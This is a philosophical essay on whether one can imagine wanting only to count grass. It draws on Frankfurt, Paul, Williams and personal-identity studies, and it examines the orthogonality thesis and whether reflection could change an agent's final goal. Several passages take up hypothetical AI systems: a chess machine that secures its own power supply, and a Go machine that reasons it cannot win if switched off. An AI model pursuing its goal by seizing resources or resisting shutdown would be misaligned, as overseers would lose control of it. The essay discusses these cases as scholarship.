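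Bradford Skow adds that readers resist a moral judgement only when they are thinking about whether it is correct. He once read a children's novel in which a father finds his runaway fourteen-year-old living in a hollow tree, admires the arrangement and goes home the next day. It didn't occur to Skow to object. Readers of a long novel about a woman who only wants to count blades of grass might likewise get used to her. But when a philosopher asks people, "Could you imagine wanting only that?", they have to consider straight away whether it is worth wanting.

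### What a person cannot bring herself to will

A borrowed wish to finish jigsaws lacks what Harry Frankfurt calls caring. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) contrasts caring about something with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. You wouldn't mind if that inclination disappeared. When you care about something, you also want to go on wanting it. You treat it as a lapse if you neglect the desire, and you try to refresh it if it fades.

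Frankfurt also imagines a desire that its owner rejects. A father who loves his son suddenly feels an impulse to kill him. He is horrified and does everything he can to keep the impulse from affecting him. Frankfurt says that the desire is real but that the father doesn't really want to kill his son and has no reason to do it. A person trying to imagine being the counter can easily produce a passing inclination to count or a compulsion to count that she hates. Neither matches the counter's goal, which nothing else in the counter opposes.

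Frankfurt treats love as a strong form of caring. Its essential part is that a person who loves something cannot help being moved by its interests and counting them as reasons, which is different from having a feeling or a belief about it. This makes caring especially hard to imagine from inside. You can picture a dewy lawn and perhaps feel a faint warmth towards it, but you can't make yourself unable to treat anything except the count as a reason, even for a minute, just by deciding to. The same account makes the counter a little less strange, since Frankfurt thinks that people can love almost anything and need no reasons to do so, as when parents love children in whom they see no particular merit.

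Frankfurt distinguishes what is inconceivable from what is unthinkable. A round square is inconceivable because its description contains a contradiction. An act is unthinkable for someone who could physically perform it but cannot bring herself to will it. Frankfurt discusses Hume's remark about preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The preference involves no logical mistake, but we would call anyone who had it crazy. Frankfurt thinks something would be wrong even with someone who calmly weighed the choice and decided to spare the world, because he had to think about it.

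A person may judge that she ought to do something and then find that she can't. For example, a woman might decide, after a long calculation, that it is right to swallow the grass pill in exchange for a large gift to a hospital, but then be unable to swallow it. Her failure shows what she cares about, but it doesn't show that her calculation was wrong or that the pill wouldn't work.

Frankfurt thinks nearly all human beings share some concerns they cannot help having. We want to stay alive, keep healthy, have at least a little contact with other people, and avoid endless boredom. We can understand someone who accepts isolation to get something else. But if somebody loved isolation for its own sake, Frankfurt says, "we would be unable to make sense of his life", although the description of such a person contains no contradiction.

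The counter is indifferent to death and isolation except where they affect the count, and Frankfurt says we cannot bring ourselves to be indifferent in this way. On his account, we should therefore expect human nature to stop us from imagining her way of caring from the inside. He traces our love of living to natural selection, which might have given another kind of creature different concerns.

### What would the new life be worth?

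L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some choices are beyond imagination because nobody can know beforehand what the outcome would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way and tends to change what they want. One of Paul's own examples is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have already changed all tell you it is wonderful, but they are judging with a vampire's tastes.

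*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* sets out the central part of her argument in two premises:

1. You can know what it is like to do something only if you have done it yourself.
2. You can even roughly determine the subjective value of what it is like only if you know what it is like.

So someone who has never had the experience cannot even roughly determine its subjective value. If one possible outcome is life as a vampire, she cannot assign it a utility. Paul concludes that the usual way of choosing, by comparing expected utilities, is irrational in these cases.

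A reply to Paul, *Expecting the Unexpected*, rejects the idea that we must know everything about an experience or nothing. New experiences resemble old ones, and the resemblance can tell us enough to assign probabilities. Someone considering the grass pill could count a lawn for a whole day, remember the jigsaw, and talk to people who have given their lives to collecting beer mats. She might then think it 60% likely that the life would feel like nothing much (0), 30% likely that it would be mildly pleasant (10), and 10% likely that it would be wretched (−50). The expected value of how it would feel is

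0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = −2

The figures are rough but good enough to compare with other options. *Experience Transformation and Imagination*, another response to Paul, suggests that people can also train their ability to imagine experiences as their own. A novelist or a nurse may be much better at it than someone who has never had to try.

The grass pill is an odd case for Paul's argument, because most of the grass-counter's experiences would be familiar. She would have damp knees and a sore back, like anyone who weeds a garden. Only the absence of every other want would be new. That is the part someone imagining her life most needs to understand, and nobody could learn what it is like by spending a day counting grass.

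But people who refuse the pill and the parent who swallows it to free her children can all choose rationally without the number Paul says they lack, because they decide by what they already care about. Paul's argument applies to someone who chooses a life for what it will be like to live it.

Asking the counter herself would not help much, since she would compare her old and new lives by how much grass she counted in each. She may also find it hard to recall what it was like to love her sister, just as we find it hard to imagine loving only the count.

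### Forty-two for three hundred years

Even people who can imagine a day as the counter usually expect the years to become unbearable. Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for this kind of expectation in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). His example, from a play by Karel Čapek, is Elina Makropulos, who drank an elixir and has now been forty-two for three hundred years. She has become cold, indifferent and bored. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

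Williams calls a desire categorical if it doesn't depend on one's being alive anyway. Someone who expects to be alive next week wants to have food then, but that desire gives her no reason to stay alive. A wish to finish a symphony does, because she has to live to finish it. Williams thinks Elina has run out of categorical desires because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman with her character has already happened to her.

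If her character changed instead, she might acquire new desires and keep going. But Williams thinks that for a future life to be worth hoping for, she must be the one who lives it, and it must be suitably related to the aims she has now in wanting to survive. An endless series of new characters may fail the second condition even if it meets the first. So an immortal either keeps her character and eventually gets bored, or changes so much that survival no longer gives her what she wanted from it.

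John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked the difference between self-exhausting pleasures and repeatable ones. A self-exhausting pleasure is one that a person has no desire to repeat, as when a man who is afraid of heights climbs a mountain once to prove that he can. Repeatable pleasures include good meals, music, sex and prayer. A person tires of these if she has them all day, but the appetite comes back after a rest, and Fischer sees no reason why it should ever stop coming back. He also points out that an endless life needn't be free of boredom to be worth living, since we don't demand this of an ordinary one.

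Fischer seems right that Williams has not shown that every fixed character must run out of things to enjoy. But his remedy depends on variety, so it would not suit the grass counter, who has nothing else to turn to while her appetite for counting recovers. She doesn't need a remedy, though, because she doesn't count for pleasure. Her one categorical desire is to count grass, and she cannot exhaust it while grass keeps growing.

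Williams might say that this makes her case worse. He thinks boredom can be a way of noticing that one's relation to one's surroundings has become poor, so a drug that removed the feeling would not improve the relation. Whether the counter's relation to her surroundings is poor depends on the standards we use. It is very poor by the standards of someone who loves music and her sister. But the counter doesn't share those standards, and she would find a concert hall poor because it has no grass to count.

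Her case therefore depends on whether every agent gets bored or only creatures like us. Frankfurt treats the wish to avoid boredom as part of human nature, so another kind of agent might lack it. He also thinks Williams has the explanation backwards in saying that our projects give us our reason to go on living. According to Frankfurt, people generally need no reason to want to live, and they look for worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored.

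Any agent that has to find good means needs a disposition that, like boredom, makes it try new methods. If the counter gets through 500 blades an hour with string and has heard that a wire grid might allow 600, she should try the grid. An agent that never gave up a method that had stopped working would do badly at almost any goal. But this disposition only makes her change her method. Human boredom also turns people against their ends, as when a man who has collected stamps for thirty years finds one evening that he no longer cares about them. Pursuing a goal doesn't seem to require that sort of boredom. A person who shudders at the thought of counting grass for ten years is probably right about how she would feel if someone made her do it with her present wants.

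### Would the counter be me?

Williams's first condition was that the person who lives the future life must be you. The pill seems to meet it on the most familiar theories of personal identity. If a person is a living human body, the counter is you, because she has the same body. John Locke's theory makes identity depend on consciousness of the past, and she remembers your childhood as her own, so she is you on that theory too. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, beliefs, intentions and desires, which hold to a greater or lesser degree. The counter keeps the memories and most of the beliefs but loses nearly all the desires, so on his view she has part of what matters.

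The grass counter would fail Williams's second condition much more clearly. If you want to survive in order to see your daughter grow up, the counter's survival won't give you that, even if the counter happens to be at her wedding. People who say "that wouldn't be me" about the pill may mean only that such a future contains nothing they want to survive for.

In five experiments reported in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols tested which changes people think someone can undergo and still be the same person. In one, volunteers read about a man who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. In different versions, he can no longer recognise objects, loses his memories, becomes apathetic or loses his moral conscience. Volunteers were least inclined to say he was still the same person when he had lost his conscience. Other experiments asked about cases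 such as a drug that alters one trait, or a friend who has changed when you meet again after forty years. Moral traits mattered most throughout. Memories, especially personal and emotional ones, also mattered, but perception mattered very little.

In 2015, the two researchers published a follow-up study of real changes. They questioned 248 relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or motor neurone disease. Relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person when the patient's moral character had changed, and memory loss made much less difference.

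Critics dispute what these answers are about. Starmans and Bloom argued in 2018 that people who call someone "a different person" usually mean that he is very unlike his former self. A woman may say it about her husband after he stops drinking, while still believing he is the man she married. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more likely to say a man was no longer the same person if he had turned from kind to cruel than if he had turned from cruel to kind. If they were judging identity alone, the two changes should count equally.

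The counter still knows that other people think cruelty is wrong, but their suffering no longer moves her. The experiments suggest that many people would therefore say she wasn't the person who took the pill. This would be evidence about how they think of persons, but not about whether she is that person or whether her goal will last. You also don't have to settle whether she is that person to imagine being her from the inside, just as you can imagine being Napoleon at Waterloo without believing that you are or could have been Napoleon.

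### Predicting change and refusing it

Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied a more ordinary task, imagining oneself with somewhat different values in ten years. *The End of History Illusion* (2013) reports six studies with more than 19,000 people. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten values were to them, such as success, security and pleasure. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older reported.

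The same pattern held for personality and for preferences, such as favourite music and best friends. In a further study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

These results don't prove that the predictions were wrong, because the researchers didn't follow the same people for ten years. The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the team checked this against an American survey that measured the same adults twice about a decade apart, and the remembered changes were close to the measured ones. They had no such check for values. Someone might also seem to predict no change while expecting quite a lot. If she thinks success may come to matter two points more or two points less to her, and has no idea which, her best single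 guess is her present score. This explanation works less well for preferences, because those questions asked whether a person's favourite would still be the same. Gregg Van Ryzin (2016) found a similar gap in the work motivations of public service professionals, and Haas and Omura (2022) found a smaller one in Japan than in the United States.

If the illusion is real, a person's feeling that her values have settled is weak evidence that they have. The illusion could also distort her choice about whether to fix them. If she expects to want much the same things at fifty as at forty, she will think she gives up almost nothing by taking a pill that makes her present values permanent. But coming to rate security above pleasure is hardly the same as swapping one final goal for another. Nobody in these studies had a single goal, or one fixed by a pill, so we can't infer from the results whether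 a fixed goal would last.

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin ran four studies asking young, healthy people about imaginary drugs that would improve traits such as reflexes, memory, concentration, social comfort, empathy and kindness. Participants also judged how fundamental such traits were to who a person is. They were much less willing to take a pill for a trait they thought fundamental, even though the pill would improve it. Moral objections didn't explain this well. How morally acceptable people found a drug strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

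The reluctance also depended on how the researchers described the drug. When an advertisement presented it as letting people be who they already were, participants were more interested in changing a fundamental trait and showed no preference for less fundamental changes. The participants were young and the choices hypothetical, so the studies don't show how older people would respond to a real pill.

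A pill for kindness strengthens a trait that a person already values and leaves her other goals alone. If people hesitate to take that pill, they will surely hesitate to take one that replaces everything they care about with counting grass. Their hesitation answers question (c), but not question (b). The effect of the advertisement suggests that some of them could be persuaded to take the grass pill, perhaps by being told that they had always been grass counters at heart.

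## What does being able or unable to imagine it prove?

An imaginability test is an argument that draws a conclusion about values from whether someone can imagine having them. Bostrom comes close to using one when he introduces the orthogonality thesis. He writes that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimal places of pi forever. Most readers will agree, but it is less clear what they have learned about such a machine, since they have only read a description of it and found nothing wrong.

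### From conceiving to possibility

Philosophers have long argued from what we can conceive to what is possible. *Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes Stephen Yablo's 1993 claim that philosophers have found no serious alternative basis for believing that something is possible. The paper suggests he may be exaggerating and lists several alternatives, such as our knowledge of what would have happened if things had gone differently.

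Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that, on Yablo's account, you have to imagine a whole situation in which a sentence is true, in enough detail, rather than just understand the sentence and agree with it.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, David Chalmers distinguishes several kinds of conceivability. The claim that 2,021 is a prime number is prima facie conceivable, because most people see no contradiction in it at first glance. It is not ideally conceivable, because anyone who reasons for long enough will find that 2,021 is 43 × 47. Both judgments concern what Chalmers calls negative conceivability, which depends only on whether reasoning can rule a claim out. A claim is positively conceivable if we can coherently picture a situation in which it is true. We can picture a flying pig, but we can't picture a situation in which 2,021 is prime.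 Picturing a textbook that lists 2,021 among the primes doesn't count, because the textbook would be wrong.

Chalmers argues that anything an ideal reasoner would find conceivable is possible, with some refinements for claims such as "water is not H₂O", which nobody could refute without chemistry. Other philosophers reject even this. But no person is an ideal reasoner, so in practice we have only our first impression and whatever checking we have done since.

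A detailed picture can also mislead us when each part of it is coherent. In a puzzle that goes back to José Benardete (1964), you are alive just before noon and there are infinitely many grim reapers. One will kill you at one o'clock if you are still alive, another at half past twelve, another at quarter past, and so on, with the time after noon halving at each step. You can't be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper's time would already have come. But no reaper can have killed you, because another with an earlier time would have killed you first. Each reaper is easy to picture, and the contradiction appears only when we put them together. The grass counter might be a similar case, since we can picture somebody very intelligent and somebody who wants only to count grass without having checked that one person could be both.

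### Transparent iron

Peter van Inwagen thinks philosophers usually stop checking far too soon. He accepts that we know a table could have stood two feet to the left, and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he denies that our own powers can tell us whether things remote from ordinary life are possible, such as a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light.

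Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote van Inwagen's description of what people might picture when they try to imagine transparent iron. A Nobel laureate thanks those who supported his long quest for it and shows a cheering crowd something that looks like a chunk of glass. The scene is coherent, but nothing in it makes the chunk iron. Van Inwagen says that to imagine transparent iron itself, we would have to imagine its structure in the kind of detail physicists need when they try to explain superconductivity.

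Van Inwagen compares our sense of what is possible with eyesight. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), people in prescientific times confidently formed false beliefs by looking. Visser (2019) adds that astronomers learned the real distances to celestial bodies once they started to use reason. Van Inwagen also suspects that some philosophers find strange things conceivable because they spend much of their time with other philosophers who do. Someone who has read about paperclip machines for ten years may find them easy to conceive for a similar reason.

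Hawke (2011), in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, defends van Inwagen's argument. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that it relies on Yablo's account, which treats "it is possible that iron is transparent" as equivalent to "there is a possible world in which iron is transparent". They think it is far from obvious that there are any possible worlds. But they defend a weaker thesis, which they think is enough to support van Inwagen's advice about method.

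Bostrom's sand counter falls between the table and the iron. Programs that count objects in photographs are ordinary, so we can easily believe in a simple machine that only counts sand. A machine that is cleverer than any human being and wants only this is much further from anything we know. Someone picturing it probably imagines a robot on a beach and a rising number on a screen. This has the same problem as the Nobel ceremony, because the scene would look the same if the machine only wanted the number to rise, or if it were counting sand until something better came along.

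### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is more precise than the remark about sand. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. His thesis is that an agent could have "more or less any level of intelligence" together with "more or less any final goal", so nearly every point represents a possible agent.

Bostrom includes "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very stupid agent might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a clever agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He adds in a note that by "possible" he means logically possible, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal we chose.

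By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition lets him take no position on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays is irrational. His argument requires only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since the man could predict his pain and plan his operations as well as anyone. Bostrom also allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, but an agent that lacked the ability to understand them could still be superb at planning.

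The thesis therefore claims less than people often think. Parfit could accept it and still think that the counter's goal is irrational, because he doesn't accuse her of planning badly. The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Bostrom says that even if they can, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

### Specifying an agent instead of picturing one

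In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to show that such agents are possible by describing how one would work. He defends a slightly narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not hopelessly complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This excludes the goal of being an idiot and any goal so complex that the agent takes five years to check it each time.

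Armstrong starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Roughly, AIXI considers every computable way its surroundings might work, gives more weight to the simpler ones, drops those that conflict with what it has observed, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. Armstrong argues that this procedure works for any utility function. As with the grass pill, the utilities can change while the probabilities stay the same. If one machine's goal is to have as many grains of sand counted as possible and another's is to have as few, they can make the same predictions about every beach and still go to different beaches.

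This is better evidence than a picture because other people can check it. A commenter on Armstrong's post checked it and found a mistake. AIXI can maximise only some function of its own sensory data, so its goal can't be to have the sand on Boracay counted. An AIXI that seemed to count sand would actually be aiming for certain camera readings, and a convincing film of the beach would meet that goal. The grass counter's goal, by contrast, is to have the real grass counted. Someone who had only pictured a robot on a beach would probably never have noticed this difference. Armstrong thanked the commenter and said he would see what needed reworking.

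AIXI also cannot run on any computer, and its computable versions need enormous resources. Armstrong tries to solve this problem with another thought experiment, in which an agent with AIXI's powers and some goal G designs the agent that would most effectively achieve G in our world. He says this second agent is the intelligent, real-world agent with goal G that we were looking for. If it could not exist, a human society that badly wanted to design one, and had a million years and huge resources, would also have to fail.

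The argument is weaker here because the agent that best achieves a goal need not share it. The super-agent might get the most sand counted by building a machine that wants money and paying it by the grain. And if some obstacle prevented clever sand counters from existing, the most effective agent available might not be very clever. Armstrong thinks it would be extraordinary to claim that such an obstacle exists, and he fairly asks his opponents to argue for it, but this leaves the construction unfinished.

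Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work, starts instead from a motive that anyone can imagine. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we wouldn't forget to eat. According to the weak form of the thesis, some possible agent would act the same way because it wants paperclips rather than money. The strong form adds that this agent faces no difficulty beyond making the paperclips, so it can be at least as good at it as someone working for the money.

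The same is true of counting grass. A mother who had to count blades of grass to free her kidnapped children would get up at five and mark her place with string, just as the counter does. Her case shows that someone can think cleverly about how to count grass, but it leaves open whether anyone could keep doing it without a reason like hers.

### A genius who denies evolution

Opponents of the thesis object that picturing a clever paperclip maximizer is misleading. We can also picture a genius who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which she thinks never happened. But we would expect a mind far more intelligent than any human to work out that species evolved, because it could reason well about any subject. These critics say we should likewise ask whether such a mind would come to see that paperclips are not worth making. We can't find out by picturing the machine, because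 we decided what it wanted before we began.

They are right about the picture, but Arbital replies that the thesis concerns which designs are possible. It is true if at least one very intelligent design would keep making paperclips, even if many others would stop and nobody ever builds the one that wouldn't. A machine of this design works out how many paperclips each plan would produce and acts on the answer. That is a question of fact, which the machine can answer without judging whether paperclips are worth anything.

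The article also considers whether this kind of argument proves too much. It says that if a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and any one of them could be the mind that wants paperclips or a mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that the number of possible minds doesn't distinguish between these cases, but answers that a mind that gets arithmetic wrong is at a disadvantage. If the grass counter believed that 2 + 2 = 5, she would find two blades in one square and two in the next, write down five, and get a different total whenever she counted the squares together. Wanting the grass counted doesn't cause errors like this.

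The genius who denies evolution resembles the bad arithmetician, because fossils will keep surprising her. The comparison with a paperclip maximizer therefore works only if a pointless goal also gets in the way of thinking, or if thinking well enough changes what an agent wants. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested how this might happen. Extreme intelligence may require being good at confusing problems that nobody knows how to formalise, and that ability may lead every mind that has it to one particular goal. Armstrong replied that we don't know enough to call this likely, but agreed that we don't know enough to rule it out.

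People who accept the thesis in some form also disagree about how efficient an agent with an arbitrary goal could be. In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the threshold were only 50%. According to the article, he thinks there is a significant probability that only certain goals can be stable in powerful machines, such as goals about their own sensory data. Nobody could settle this by imagining the machines, since a 50% efficient one would look much like a 95% efficient one.

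### "I can imagine it, so it is possible"

How much this argument proves depends on what the person imagined. If she pictured only a woman kneeling on a lawn, that woman could equally be a botanist. The evidence is better if she has worked out how the grass counter makes plans, what the counter does when her sister falls ill and what she says to the doctor with the antidote, and has found no contradiction. In the same way, someone who has tried dividing 2,021 by every prime up to 41 has better evidence that it is prime than someone who has only glanced at it, but he is still wrong, because 2,021 is 43 × 47.

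The argument fails completely if "possible" means that something could happen in the actual world. We can conceive of a ball that travels at a billion metres per second, but the laws of physics rule it out because that is more than three times the speed of light. Similarly, even if we find no contradiction in the description of the grass pill, we can't infer that a human brain could have such a goal or that any drug could put it there.

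### "I can imagine it, so it is stable"

We can easily picture a pencil balanced on its point, but we wouldn't expect it to stay that way for long. Bostrom's example of a brilliant agent with an urgent desire to be stupid is similar. An agent could be in this state, but the state doesn't last, because the agent will use its brilliance to get what it wants and may soon no longer be brilliant.

Someone who imagines the counter at eighty, still counting, has assumed that she kept her goal, which is what he meant to prove. To find out whether she would keep it, he has to start from what she is like just after taking the pill and work out what she would do next. The argument about Gandhi and the murder pill does this, because it starts from what Gandhi wants when someone offers him the pill.

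A specification can also help, although AIXI doesn't, because it can't modify itself. Arbital reports that by early 2017 researchers had specified agents that can reason about themselves without losing their goals and can start with any utility function. The computing time these agents need grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they consider. If we take this to mean 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 5 needs about 4 billion steps and a statement of size 6 needs about 18 billion billion. These results are good evidence that an arbitrary goal could be stable in some possible agent, but much weaker evidence that it could be stable in one that has to make decisions in a reasonable time.

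### "I cannot imagine it, so it is impossible"

Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from one with 999 sides, but both are possible. In an example closer to the counter, van Inwagen says that we cannot imagine a pure colour other than red, yellow, green and blue. He concludes only that we can't know whether such a colour is possible.

People may fail to imagine being the counter because they can't switch off their own feelings or because humans are built to care about certain things. Neither reason would show that she is impossible. To show that, we would have to find something wrong with the description of her. Arbital gives the example of wanting the number of apples on a table to be even and odd at the same time. We can't imagine achieving this, and we can say why, since any number that satisfies one half of the goal violates the other.

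Someone who thinks the grass counter is impossible should be able to point to a conflict of this kind. Defenders of the guise of the good try to do so by arguing that she can't want to count grass while seeing no good in it. If they are right, she is impossible even if everybody finds her easy to imagine.

### "I cannot imagine it, so my own values are stable"

A woman tries to imagine caring only about how many blades of grass she counts, and can't. She feels reassured that her love for her sister would survive any amount of reflection. We can work out how much her failure supports this conclusion about her own values.

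Let S be the claim that her present values are reflectively stable. Let F be her failure to imagine the counter's goal. Bayes' rule says that

P(S | F) / P(not S | F) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(F | S) / P(F | not S)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often people fail if their values are stable with how often they fail if their values are not.

Suppose she was 60% confident in S beforehand, so her odds were 3 to 2. If people fail 90% of the time whether or not their values are stable, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. Her odds stay at 3 to 2, and her failure is no evidence about whether her values are stable, however strongly she felt it. Likewise, if people fail to imagine the counter's goal 90% of the time whether or not it would be stable, their failure is no evidence about its stability.

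The ratio differs from 1 only if stability affects how often people fail. Perhaps people with unstable values find it easier to set them aside in imagination, and fail only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for people with stable values. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and her confidence that her values are stable rises from 60% to 69%. She would have learned more by succeeding, because people with stable values would succeed only 10% of the time and the others 40%. The ratio would then be 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and her confidence would fall to 27%.

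A person can't learn much from failing at something that nearly everybody fails at. If 60% of people have stable values and 90% of all people fail, her confidence that her own values are stable can rise from 60% to at most 67% (0.6 / 0.9), even if everyone with stable values fails.

The ratio could also be less than 1. People who can imagine other final goals may have compared their own values with them and kept the ones they still endorsed, while people who can't may never have examined their values. If 80% of people with stable values fail to imagine other final goals, and 95% of everyone else fails, the ratio is about 0.84, and the woman's failure should lower her confidence to 56%.

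To measure the ratio, researchers could ask a large group of people to imagine the counter's goal, record who fails, and then see whose values survive years of reflection. A different goal would probably work better. Hardly anyone is at risk of coming to care only about grass, so the ability to imagine it may have little to do with the changes people undergo. The young Russian nobleman would have learned more about his ideals by trying to imagine, from the inside, wanting to keep his estates.

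## Can reasoning lead an agent to give up its final goal?

Whether a person's values survive years of reflection depends partly on how she reflects. Question (d) was whether the counter would go on endorsing her goal after the pill created her. The pill would hold the goal in place even if she came to reject it, so we have to ask whether her reasoning would lead her to keep the goal if the pill had given it to her without making it permanent.

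### A procedure for revising goals

Let V be the set of an agent's final goals, and let R be the procedure she uses to reflect on them. R takes V and returns a set of goals R(V), which may or may not be the same. V is reflectively stable if

R(V) = V

that is, if she reflects and ends up with the goals she started with. Mathematicians call such a V a fixed point of R, though it need not be permanent.

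Suppose the grass counter considers becoming a teacher, and compares goals only by how much grass would get counted if she adopted each one. She keeps her current goal, for the same reason she would refuse the antidote, so R(V) = V. Almost any goal passes this test unless someone bargains with the agent or threatens it, as the kidnapper did to the paperclip machine.

Now suppose she compares goals by some other standard W, such as how much good they do for other people. Teaching is much better by that standard. If she chooses by W alone, V plays no part in her choice, and everyone who reflects in this way ends up with the same goal.

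R could also mix the two standards. Suppose counting scores 100 by the number of blades and 0 by W, while teaching scores roughly 0 by the number of blades and 60 by W. If W has weight k and the number of blades has weight 1 − k, she switches to teaching only when

60k > 100(1 − k)

which means that k must be above 62.5%. An independent standard therefore makes it possible for her to give up her goal, but doesn't guarantee that she will. People who disagree about whether reasoning could change an agent's final goal mostly disagree about what R contains.

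### Where would reflection stop?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an agent intelligent enough to be dangerous could also question its own goals. An ordinary chess program deals only with the board, so it threatens nobody. Omohundro imagines a chess machine that works out that it needs electricity to win and sets about securing the supply. To do this, it has to consider its situation beyond the game. An adult playing chess with a small child can go further and decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon think it would be arbitrary to assume that a machine able to reason about its power supply would stop short of asking whether winning matters.

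They consider four reasons a very intelligent agent might keep a pointless goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the result. None of these seems promising to them, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They add that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could do the same.

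Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do all the thinking that people can. The grass counter could too, because the pill doesn't change her intelligence, and she could write a competent essay on whether anyone should count grass.

Häggström also rules out an agent that revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. In the theory of artificial intelligence, he says, an agent's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so a machine that keeps making paperclips hasn't revised its goal. This works as a convention about machines but is less convincing for people. A smoker can decide that cigarettes aren't worth it and then light one. If the counter decided that counting grass wasn't worth it and kept counting, she would still have her goal in Häggström's sense, but she would no longer endorse it.

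It is harder to predict whether an agent would reflect on its final goal. It will often think about its instrumental goals, because it needs good ones, but Häggström leaves open how often it would examine its final one. People seem to do this more than other animals, so cleverer agents might do it even more, though he admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that the answer may depend on the agent's design. The counter has a reason to limit such reflection, since at 500 blades an hour she would count 1,500 fewer blades if she spent a three-hour evening wondering about the meaning of her life.

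The remaining possibility is that she would reflect but keep her goal, which Häggström expects except in special cases such as the kidnapper's threat. A paperclip machine that considers preserving ecosystems instead would still compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so its R contains only V.

Müller and Cannon need R to contain something more, and their evidence is that people revise their goals. But they also observe that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another one. The adult who lets the child win cares about the child as well as chess. Examples like this show that agents with several goals can revise them, but not that an agent with only one could.

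### Considering a claim and accepting it

Müller and Cannon imagine a machine that plays the board game Go and is far more intelligent than any existing program. Those who accept the orthogonality thesis expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not to conclude that some things are more important than its winning or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon ask why the machine could have the first thought but not the other two.

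Häggström replies that "accessible" could mean two things. A claim is weakly accessible to an agent that can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is. Any claim that people can consider is weakly accessible to the Go machine. But intelligence helps an agent reject false claims, so a more intelligent agent may be less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is not better when the number of wins stays the same, and the machine's intelligence would lead it to reject the claim about promises.

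This reply depends on what the agent means by "better". The counter learned to talk long before she took the pill, so she understands a neighbour who tells her it would be better to visit her sister in hospital. She could even agree, in the neighbour's sense of "better".

Häggström answers cases like this separately. Suppose we define an act as worse if it breaks more of the Ten Commandments. The Go machine can work out that killing everybody would be worse in this sense, but it still only cares about Go, so this strongly accessible claim makes no difference to what it does. The counter could likewise accept everything her neighbour says and go back to counting.

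Häggström also suggests that people change their goals so readily because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, so they try out several until one suits them. He thinks a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose is almost as single-minded as such a machine. But many addicts want to stop, so unlike the counter, they have other goals that give them a reason to regret what they do.

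### Does the goal count as narrow if the agent can drop it?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip machine couldn't discover that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched had never simply wanted paperclips, just as someone who would stop counting blades of grass to do something worthier never simply wanted to count them.

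This can look like settling the question by definition. Suppose a woman counts grass for forty years, spends a week helping at a hospice, and never counts another blade. We could say that she had only ever wanted to count grass until she found something worthier. But we could redescribe any change of goal this way. If a man gets tired of his stamps, we could say that he had always wanted to collect stamps for thirty years and then stop. If we allow all such redescriptions, nobody can ever change a final goal, and the claim that final goals are stable is trivial.

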